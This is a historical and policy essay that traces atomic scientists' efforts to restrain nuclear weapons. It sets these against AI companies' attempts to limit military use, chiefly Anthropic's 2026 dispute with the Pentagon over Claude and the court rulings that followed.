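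Szilard and his friends then recruited other laboratories. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and the editor of the main American physics journal joined the scheme. They still needed Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which had reported in March that fission releases neutrons. In early April the team refused to hold back its next paper, which appeared on 22 April. In it, the team estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

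The French refused for several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement. As far as they knew, only two refugees loosely attached to Columbia's physics department were promoting it, and Fermi had written to them without mentioning secrecy. Weart thinks they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had proposed it. Szilard understood the danger better than almost anyone, but he didn't have enough standing to make others act on it.

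After the April paper, George Thomson warned the British government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, scientists wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office, and the paper may also have encouraged Soviet research. Secrecy in Paris would probably only have delayed these programmes. Ord notes that after learning about fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another.

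Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite to slow them down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him. German scientists got the measurement wrong and relied on heavy water instead, which they could never get enough of. Louis Turner, at Princeton, also withheld a paper showing that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium. He did not realise that this was the easiest route to a bomb.

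The US government had told physicists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary. In June 1940, after two Berkeley scientists reported an important step towards plutonium, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. Within weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published on the subject. But Soviet scientists noticed that well-known names had disappeared from the journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

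Censorship is the best evidence that developing the technology gave these scientists control over its spread, since only the people who made a discovery could withhold it. Its effect is less clear. Soviet scientists published accurate measurements for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. According to MIRI's summary of Grace's study, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that project ended up far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

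The scientists lost control of the voluntary censorship system they had created, which turned into military secrecy between 1939 and 1943. They had expected the system to be temporary, but the army later used secrecy to limit what they could say about the bomb.

### Building the bomb before Germany could

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee, but the government spent only about $15 million on the subject in the next three years, compared with about $1.8 billion in the three years after that. Many popular histories nonetheless treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project.

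Wellerstein thinks the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without the letter. The turning point came from Britain, where the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had worked out that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. They told the government in a secret memorandum instead of publishing. A British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but the chairman of the American committee filed the British report away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He convinced the physicist Ernest Lawrence, among others, and the British findings also persuaded Vannevar Bush, who had the power to expand the project.

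Scientists therefore had a great deal of influence over whether governments tried to build the bomb. Officials were slow to act until a few determined physicists persuaded them. But it is much easier to persuade a government at war to acquire a powerful weapon than to persuade it not to use one.

Their fear of Germany was reasonable. Germany had a military nuclear project by 1939, and it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could probably have afforded a bomb. But about half of the German nuclear physicists cited by other scientists before 1933 had emigrated, and the project never achieved a sustained chain reaction. After the war, Einstein said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

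Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt to build a bomb, and in December he left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American one.

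Rotblat, often described as the only scientist to leave for moral reasons, may not have left for those reasons alone. His family was trapped in Poland, and he had refused to take British or American nationality. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the head of the British team pushed him out to avoid a dispute with Groves over foreign scientists. Rotblat also went on teaching physics to people who would work on Britain's bomb. His convictions seem to have been sincere, and he later campaigned for disarmament for decades. But even on his own account, he stayed for about nine months after Groves's remark, and his departure did nothing to stop the project.

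### Advice on using the bomb, 1944 and 1945

Bohr wanted to prevent an arms race by bringing the Soviet Union into an agreement on atomic weapons before the bomb was ready. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that he raised the danger with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Roosevelt that August. Ord believes that Bohr won Roosevelt over and that Churchill then blocked the plan. But Bush recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that Roosevelt had seen Bohr only briefly, was very worried about security and wanted to know whether people trusted Bohr.

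In September Roosevelt and Churchill rejected telling the world about the bomb to reach an international agreement. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities, to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. Bush was nearly as powerless, and complained in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt had negotiated with Churchill about the project's future without asking his American advisers. When Roosevelt died, officials in Washington couldn't find an authenticated copy of what he had agreed. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill had to send them a photograph of it.

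The next attempts came from the project's laboratory in Chicago. It had solved its main problems by then, so its scientists had more time to think about the post-war world than their colleagues at Los Alamos did, according to CERN Courier. In June 1945 seven of them, including Szilard, wrote a report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States couldn't keep its lead by hiding basic science or buying up uranium, and that other countries might catch up in only three or four years. It recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack on Japan would make it hard to persuade anyone that America wanted to abolish such weapons.

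The Franck Report also addressed readers who thought international control was hopeless. It argued that if an arms race was inevitable, America should delay it until it had a larger stockpile, and that using the bomb would prove to other countries that it worked. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, close to the report's estimate of the American lead.

James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticising the authors for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report, but the committee advising him had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb on Japan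 as soon as possible and without warning.

That committee had its own scientific panel, made up of Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi. On 16 June, their *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) said that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They acknowledged that other scientists disagreed, and recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used and inviting suggestions for cooperation. In July, Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. The government followed the panel's advice where that advice supported existing plans and largely ignored the rest.

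The panel added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" over atomic energy and no special competence to solve the political and military problems it created. This was probably correct, but it meant that the scientists with the best access to officials didn't claim that building the bomb entitled them to a say in its use.

Szilard made a last attempt in July. He first petitioned President Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the war against Japan, and 59 people in Chicago signed. To win more support, he wrote a milder version, which he and 69 others in Chicago signed. This version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Dozens more signed at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, before the army stopped the petition there. Teller planned to circulate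 it at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer told him scientists had no business applying political pressure.

Truman never saw the petition. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces its route from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy and to Groves, who kept it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret. Officials later made lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Few of the signers kept working on weapons after the war.

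It is hard to know whether a better messenger could have changed the outcome. By June the most senior advisers already agreed on using the bomb, and the scientists were divided. The scientists had also lost most of their bargaining power. Ord points out that elite scientists were among the project's scarcest resources, and that the plutonium bomb probably wouldn't have been ready in time without three particular experts. If many of the scientists had set conditions in 1943, Groves might have had to listen. But they were afraid of Germany then and wanted to go faster, and by the time they wanted to slow down, they had almost finished the design and the army had the bombs.

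### Organising in public after the war

After Hiroshima, scientists could speak more openly, and many campaigned. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, recounts that the founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", meaning that other countries could work out the science for themselves. People who had worked on the Franck report helped start the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which still warns the public about nuclear war.

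Their first big campaign was over who would control atomic energy in the United States. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that gave military officers a large role and set heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi endorsed it. Hundreds of less prominent scientists opposed it, lobbying Congress and speaking to newspapers and civic groups. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave control to a civilian commission.

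Civilian control was a real achievement, and a civilian department still oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The campaigners' work on the bomb made people want to hear from them, but they won by appealing to the public and Congress, against the advice of the scientists closest to the government. However, the Act kept strict secrecy, and Wellerstein describes how the commission's leaders tried several times to reform the rules and failed. Civilian control also did not prevent a buildup, and by the mid-1960s the United States had more than 30,000 nuclear weapons.

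Scientists also helped write the American plan for international control. In early 1946 a group led by Oppenheimer proposed that an international agency run every dangerous activity, such as mining uranium and making bomb material, and leave safer research to individual countries. *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) praised this division because it limited the agency to work that threatened international security. The division would also have simplified inspection, since any country caught doing the dangerous work itself would have been breaking the rules.

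Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a modified plan to the United Nations in June. It added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union replied with its own plan, which would have banned the weapons first and left most of the controls for later. Each government's plan would have required the other to take a large risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to open itself to inspection and stop trying to build a bomb of its own.

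Negotiations failed by the end of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945 and conflicts of interest around the world. The American government had lost hope by the middle of the year. The scientists strongly influenced what the United States proposed, more than they had achieved during the war, but they couldn't make either government accept the risks. Part of the idea survives in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes but doesn't own them.

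### The hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet test in August 1949, some scientists and officials wanted an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its power from fusing light nuclei. The civilian commission consulted its scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, which unanimously opposed the programme in October. Most members thought the United States should never build such a weapon, while Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the country to invite others to join a pledge not to build one. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the argument that holding back would "symbolize the sincerity" of America's wish to end the arms race.

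Teller and Lawrence argued for the hydrogen bomb, as did military leaders and members of Congress. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, at first refused to take part but joined after the Korean War began. Oppenheimer's opposition also weakened in 1951, when Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, which Oppenheimer later called "technically so sweet". The advisers who opposed the bomb had official positions and great prestige and were nearly unanimous, but they lost because the president could listen to other experts.

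American bombs did not stay ahead for long, as Ord's dates show:

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |

The Soviet device of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union tested a closer equivalent of the American hydrogen bomb in 1955. Supporters of the American programme could argue that the short gap proved them right, since the Soviet Union was already working on a fusion bomb, while opponents could argue that two or three years of superiority had added very little safety. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have refrained from building a hydrogen bomb if Truman had.

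In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges covered his past links with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and Teller testified against him. The US government cancelled the decision in 2022, long after his death. An adviser on secret weapons needs secret information, so a government can end the adviser's influence by withdrawing access, however much the adviser knows about the weapons.

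### The 1963 test ban

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public fear of radioactive fallout had been growing since the mid-1950s. Linus Pauling, a chemist who had not worked on the bomb, collected signatures against testing from thousands of scientists, and other researchers found radioactive strontium from fallout in children's teeth. Inside government, Bethe and other scientists studied how well instruments could detect a secret test, which helped negotiators learn what kinds of ban they could verify.

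Szilard played a smaller part than his reputation might suggest. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, says that Szilard had minimal influence on the Kennedy administration. In 1960 Szilard criticised the inspection system that negotiators were discussing, and he later argued that some tests might make an arms control agreement more likely. He also helped promote the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed arms control informally, and founded a group to support political candidates who opposed the arms race.

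The treaty greatly reduced fallout, and it is still in force. But it allowed underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, and both continued to develop new weapons. It was signed when voters were worried about their children's health, a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Scientists who had built the bomb supplied some of the technical evidence, but much of the pressure for a treaty came from people who had never worked on the bomb.

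### Weighing the scientists' record

Ord concludes that the atomic scientists had significant foresight and some notable successes, but did not obviously do good overall. This seems fair for the war years. They helped create the bomb and failed to affect how Truman used it. Their work also helped the Soviet Union, whose spies collected about 10,000 pages of material and probably saved its programme one or two years. But the scientists couldn't have known that Germany would fail to build a bomb, and the consequences of being wrong about Hitler would have been enormous. Ord says little about what they did after 1945, when they helped win civilian control and the test ban, so his verdict may be a bit harsh as a judgement of their whole careers.

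Grace's findings suggest that Szilard deserves less credit than popular histories give him, and also less blame. His patent achieved little, and the committee that followed Einstein's letter doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration. The secrecy campaign mattered more. If the bomb would have come at about the same time without him, he did little harm by asking for it, but he also never had much control over it.

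The scientists' successes had different causes. They could withhold results in 1940 because they had made the discoveries themselves. Oppenheimer's group needed technical knowledge to design its plan for international control. The campaign for civilian control relied on both public organising and the standing of people who had built the bomb, while the test ban depended more on outsiders. Private advice about using the bomb failed every time, which fits Burja and Lerangis's view that only decision-makers can rely on being heard.

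That doesn't prove public campaigns work better than private advice. During the war, scientists could have gone to prison for speaking publicly, and officials had nearly made up their minds. In 1946 Congress had not yet decided who should run atomic energy, so persuasion had a better chance. The scientists seem to have kept some influence after the state took over, mainly on questions politicians still considered open.

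### How far the comparison with AI goes

Researchers often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Critics point out that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz argues that nuclear history can still be useful, for example by showing why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

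Some differences make control harder for AI. Inspectors can look for uranium mines, enrichment plants and test explosions, but AI is easier to hide and many more organisations can develop it. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that people had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city before they debated how to control it, while AI might not cause such a visible disaster first. They warn against relying too much on the nuclear case, since it is a single episode whose outcome one large shock could have changed.

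Ord thinks the most useful warning may be about spying. Even the Manhattan Project's secrets reached rivals between about two months and two years after each breakthrough, so a company that plans to build powerful AI first and then make it safe might have very little time for the second step.

Ownership is the difference between the atomic bomb and AI that most affects their builders' influence. The Los Alamos scientists worked in a government laboratory with government uranium, and none of them could have refused to hand over a finished bomb. Private companies own today's leading AI models, so they can at least try to refuse.

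## Refusing the state as a supplier: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes. The government blacklisted the company and bought from its rivals. The case is the clearest test so far of whether a private AI company can maintain limits on how its own government uses its models.

### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts how the relationship then broke down.

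The Pentagon used Claude under looser terms than ordinary customers. It could use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, for example. But its terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

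In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" do what the Pentagon asked.

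More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

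Hegseth used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts:

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
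| Latest ruling | Designation struck down, 27 August | Designation upheld, 25 September |

Congress wrote Section 3252 because it feared attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers, and the Pentagon's early instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Hegseth's use of these powers against Anthropic was unprecedented.

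### The Pentagon's case

Elected politicians answer to voters for how the country fights, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, a commander would have to obey several companies' policies as well as the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that no vendor would have a veto over the department. The British government made much the same complaint about Apple's encryption.

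Pentagon officials also doubted that they could rely on Anthropic in a crisis. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said the company's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception, a call nobody would want to make during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports connected this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

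The technical argument is harder to dismiss. Anthropic could in principle train a future Claude to refuse certain military tasks, and because nobody can fully inspect a trained model, soldiers might discover this only when they needed Claude. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

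The Pentagon said it wanted to do neither of the things Anthropic had banned. The radio station WFMD reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and denied any interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. This makes it harder to see what operational harm the bans would have done. But people can disagree about what counts as mass surveillance, and the Pentagon didn't want to settle those disagreements with a supplier's lawyers.

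### Anthropic's case

Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. It banned the use of Claude in autonomous weapons because it thought Claude couldn't yet run them reliably, and that a mistake could be disastrous. This was a judgement about current models, and Amodei has acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. A company that has tested a model probably knows more than its customer about how the model fails, so its expertise should count on this kind of question.

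The objection to surveillance was partly about rights. American agencies can already buy some records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. A human analyst could never read them all, but an AI model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. Amodei told Michael that existing law was not written with this in mind. If he is right, a promise to do only what is lawful offers little protection.

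Anthropic denied that it was trying to command the military. It had told the Pentagon in advance what it wouldn't sell, and it repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. The two bans had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, and during that time the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance and praised its work.

Both sides seem partly right. The Pentagon doesn't have to buy a product with conditions it dislikes, and Anthropic can refuse to remove those conditions. They could have ended the contract. The courts had to decide whether the government could also punish the company for refusing.

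### What the courts decided

Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. In the reasoning quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a conflict. As MeriTalk explained, defence contractors then couldn't use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it for anything else, and civilian agencies could keep buying it.

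In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, which has little to do with a supplier openly insisting on contract terms.

The government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale came from a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyers stopped defending Michael's claim. They also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a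 danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, holding that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the judges' view that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic had no hidden switch, but said that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves.

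The majority also saw no retaliation. In its view, Hegseth excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term he considered essential, not for its opinions about AI. It thought any failure to give notice was harmless by then, because Anthropic had asked Hegseth to reconsider and he had refused.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had been honest about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

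The two courts interpreted different laws, and the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But they disagreed about why Hegseth acted, and the evidence Lin described makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's public criticism played no part. The majority's point about training was stronger. The Pentagon does test each new model before using it, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions, as AI safety researchers often say.

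The majority treated a company's power to shape its model's behaviour as part of the danger, which is bad for builders who hope to influence use through design. Every AI developer has that power, so under this reasoning a developer would avoid the label mainly by keeping the government's trust.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees that the majority relied too much on a dictionary and too little on the threats Congress had in mind. The court had not responded by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted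 that it would probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the designation stays in force.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't restore the use restrictions. Anthropic isn't asking judges to make the Pentagon buy Claude, and Lin said that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. The litigation will decide what consequences the government can impose on a company that refuses, which matters to any other company considering it.

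### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected, but OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI planned to run the models only in the cloud, keep its safety systems in place and involve staff with security clearances.

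OpenAI's wording on weapons was weaker than Anthropic's ban. It barred the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons on their own, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. That policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which isn't the same as requiring a person to approve every attack. OpenAI argued that the contract fixed these rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the restriction by rewriting its policy. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the safety layer OpenAI had agreed to "safety theater". He was hardly neutral, but Anthropic did want limits beyond existing law, while OpenAI mostly wrote existing law into its contract.

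After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a term to their contract saying that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the original deal. The added term is the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal influenced a rival. Without the dispute, few people would have read the contract closely, and the Pentagon would have had less reason to concede anything. OpenAI got some protection without being blacklisted, which suggests that the Pentagon objected less to what Anthropic wanted to ban than to a supplier imposing the bans.

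Other companies seem to have asked for less. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems before Anthropic's deadline. In April Google, which had withdrawn from the military's Project Maven in 2018, reportedly agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Its contract reportedly stated that the AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful military decisions.

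| Company | Uses allowed | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (refused) | Most military uses | Banned mass surveillance | Banned lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance | Limited where law or policy requires human control |
| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Mass surveillance "not intended" | "Not intended" without appropriate human oversight |
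| xAI (as reported) | All lawful uses | No known extra limit | No known extra limit |

If all four companies had insisted on Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to compel one of the companies. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to stand with Anthropic. Google and OpenAI may have shared some of Anthropic's worries, but they also stood to gain business from its blacklisting.

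The Pentagon had little trouble replacing Anthropic's models. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off them and expected to finish that month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). So the refusal denied the military only one company's models, after a changeover of roughly seven months. It might have achieved more if Claude had been the only model good enough for the work.

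### Costs and public support

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

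These figures are Anthropic's own forecasts of what would happen if no court intervened. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin reasonably gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then. But the designation under the 2018 law was in force throughout, and it didn't stop investors from considering a valuation close to $2 trillion. Anthropic could apparently afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. A smaller company, or one that sold mainly to the military, might not have survived long enough to win in court.

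The refusal made Anthropic more popular with some of the public. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the day after the blacklisting. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google supported the company in briefs to the D.C. Circuit. This support may have helped Anthropic recruit staff and win customers, but it didn't persuade the Pentagon. In his memo, Michael treated the publicity as a reason to distrust the company.

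### What the refusal changed

Anthropic still decides which uses it will sell Claude for, but it gave up a large customer to keep that control. Its leaders could have avoided that loss by signing, which makes their sincerity easier to believe. Burja and Lerangis thought it essential to be the decision-maker, and the refusal shows both the value and the limits of that position. Amodei could make a decision that Szilard never could, but it applied only to Anthropic.

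The dispute has so far changed the law little, and perhaps for the worse. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to ban the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation. The dispute clearly drew attention to both uses, but the bill has not become law. By contrast, Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, it will give future Secretaries a precedent for excluding companies that refuse their demands. Anthropic may still win legal protection for other suppliers, but for now the case has made the government's powers clearer and broader.

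The effect on what the military does is the hardest to judge. The Pentagon denies wanting either of the disputed uses, and outsiders can't inspect classified work to check. Even if neither use has happened, Anthropic may not be the reason, because law, military policy or the limits of the technology might have prevented both anyway. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, the company still couldn't have seen whether officials obeyed them. A written ban might have helped modestly by giving a worried officer or government lawyer something to cite.

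The government came back to Anthropic for a capability it couldn't easily get elsewhere. When the company announced its Mythos model in April, with unusually strong hacking abilities, White House officials discussed working with the company, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model within weeks. Anthropic's technical lead was evidently enough to make officials deal with a company the government had called a security risk, but there is no public sign that they accepted either of the two bans in return.

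## Steering an AI company from inside: boards, charters and staff

Amodei could refuse the Pentagon's terms because he ran Anthropic. Most safety-minded researchers don't run a company, and even a chief executive can lose an argument with directors, investors or staff. Founders and employees at DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore tried to commit their companies to caution before it becomes expensive.

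### DeepMind's bargain with Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Facebook had also wanted to buy it, which put the founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, in a strong position to set conditions. They asked Google to keep their technology out of military use and to create an ethics board to oversee it, and Google agreed.

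Google never said who sat on DeepMind's ethics board. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the board had met only once, in August 2015, at Elon Musk's company SpaceX. According to the same report, DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, and Google responded by raising pay for them and their staff. The founders also spent years negotiating for a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended those talks in 2021.

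Google had little reason to agree. It owned DeepMind outright and covered its losses, and in 2019 it wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept their models and computers. They had the most bargaining power before the sale, and they used it to get an ethics board whose powers nobody outside could verify. Hassabis gained a different kind of influence in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put him in charge. He seems to have earned that by being useful to Google, not through the ethics board.

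### Google's staff and the weapons pledge

Google's employees had no formal power over its contracts. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held most of the shareholder votes. In early 2018, employees learned that Google was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned.

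In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. The staff had clearly changed what their company did, and the company lost business for a while as a result.

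They didn't stop Project Maven, which continued with other suppliers. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, until February 2025, when the company removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Hassabis, who had helped to win the promise against military use in 2014, co-wrote the post explaining the new approach. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. We can't tell from Google's decision alone whether his views had drifted towards his employer's or he had decided that the world had become more dangerous.

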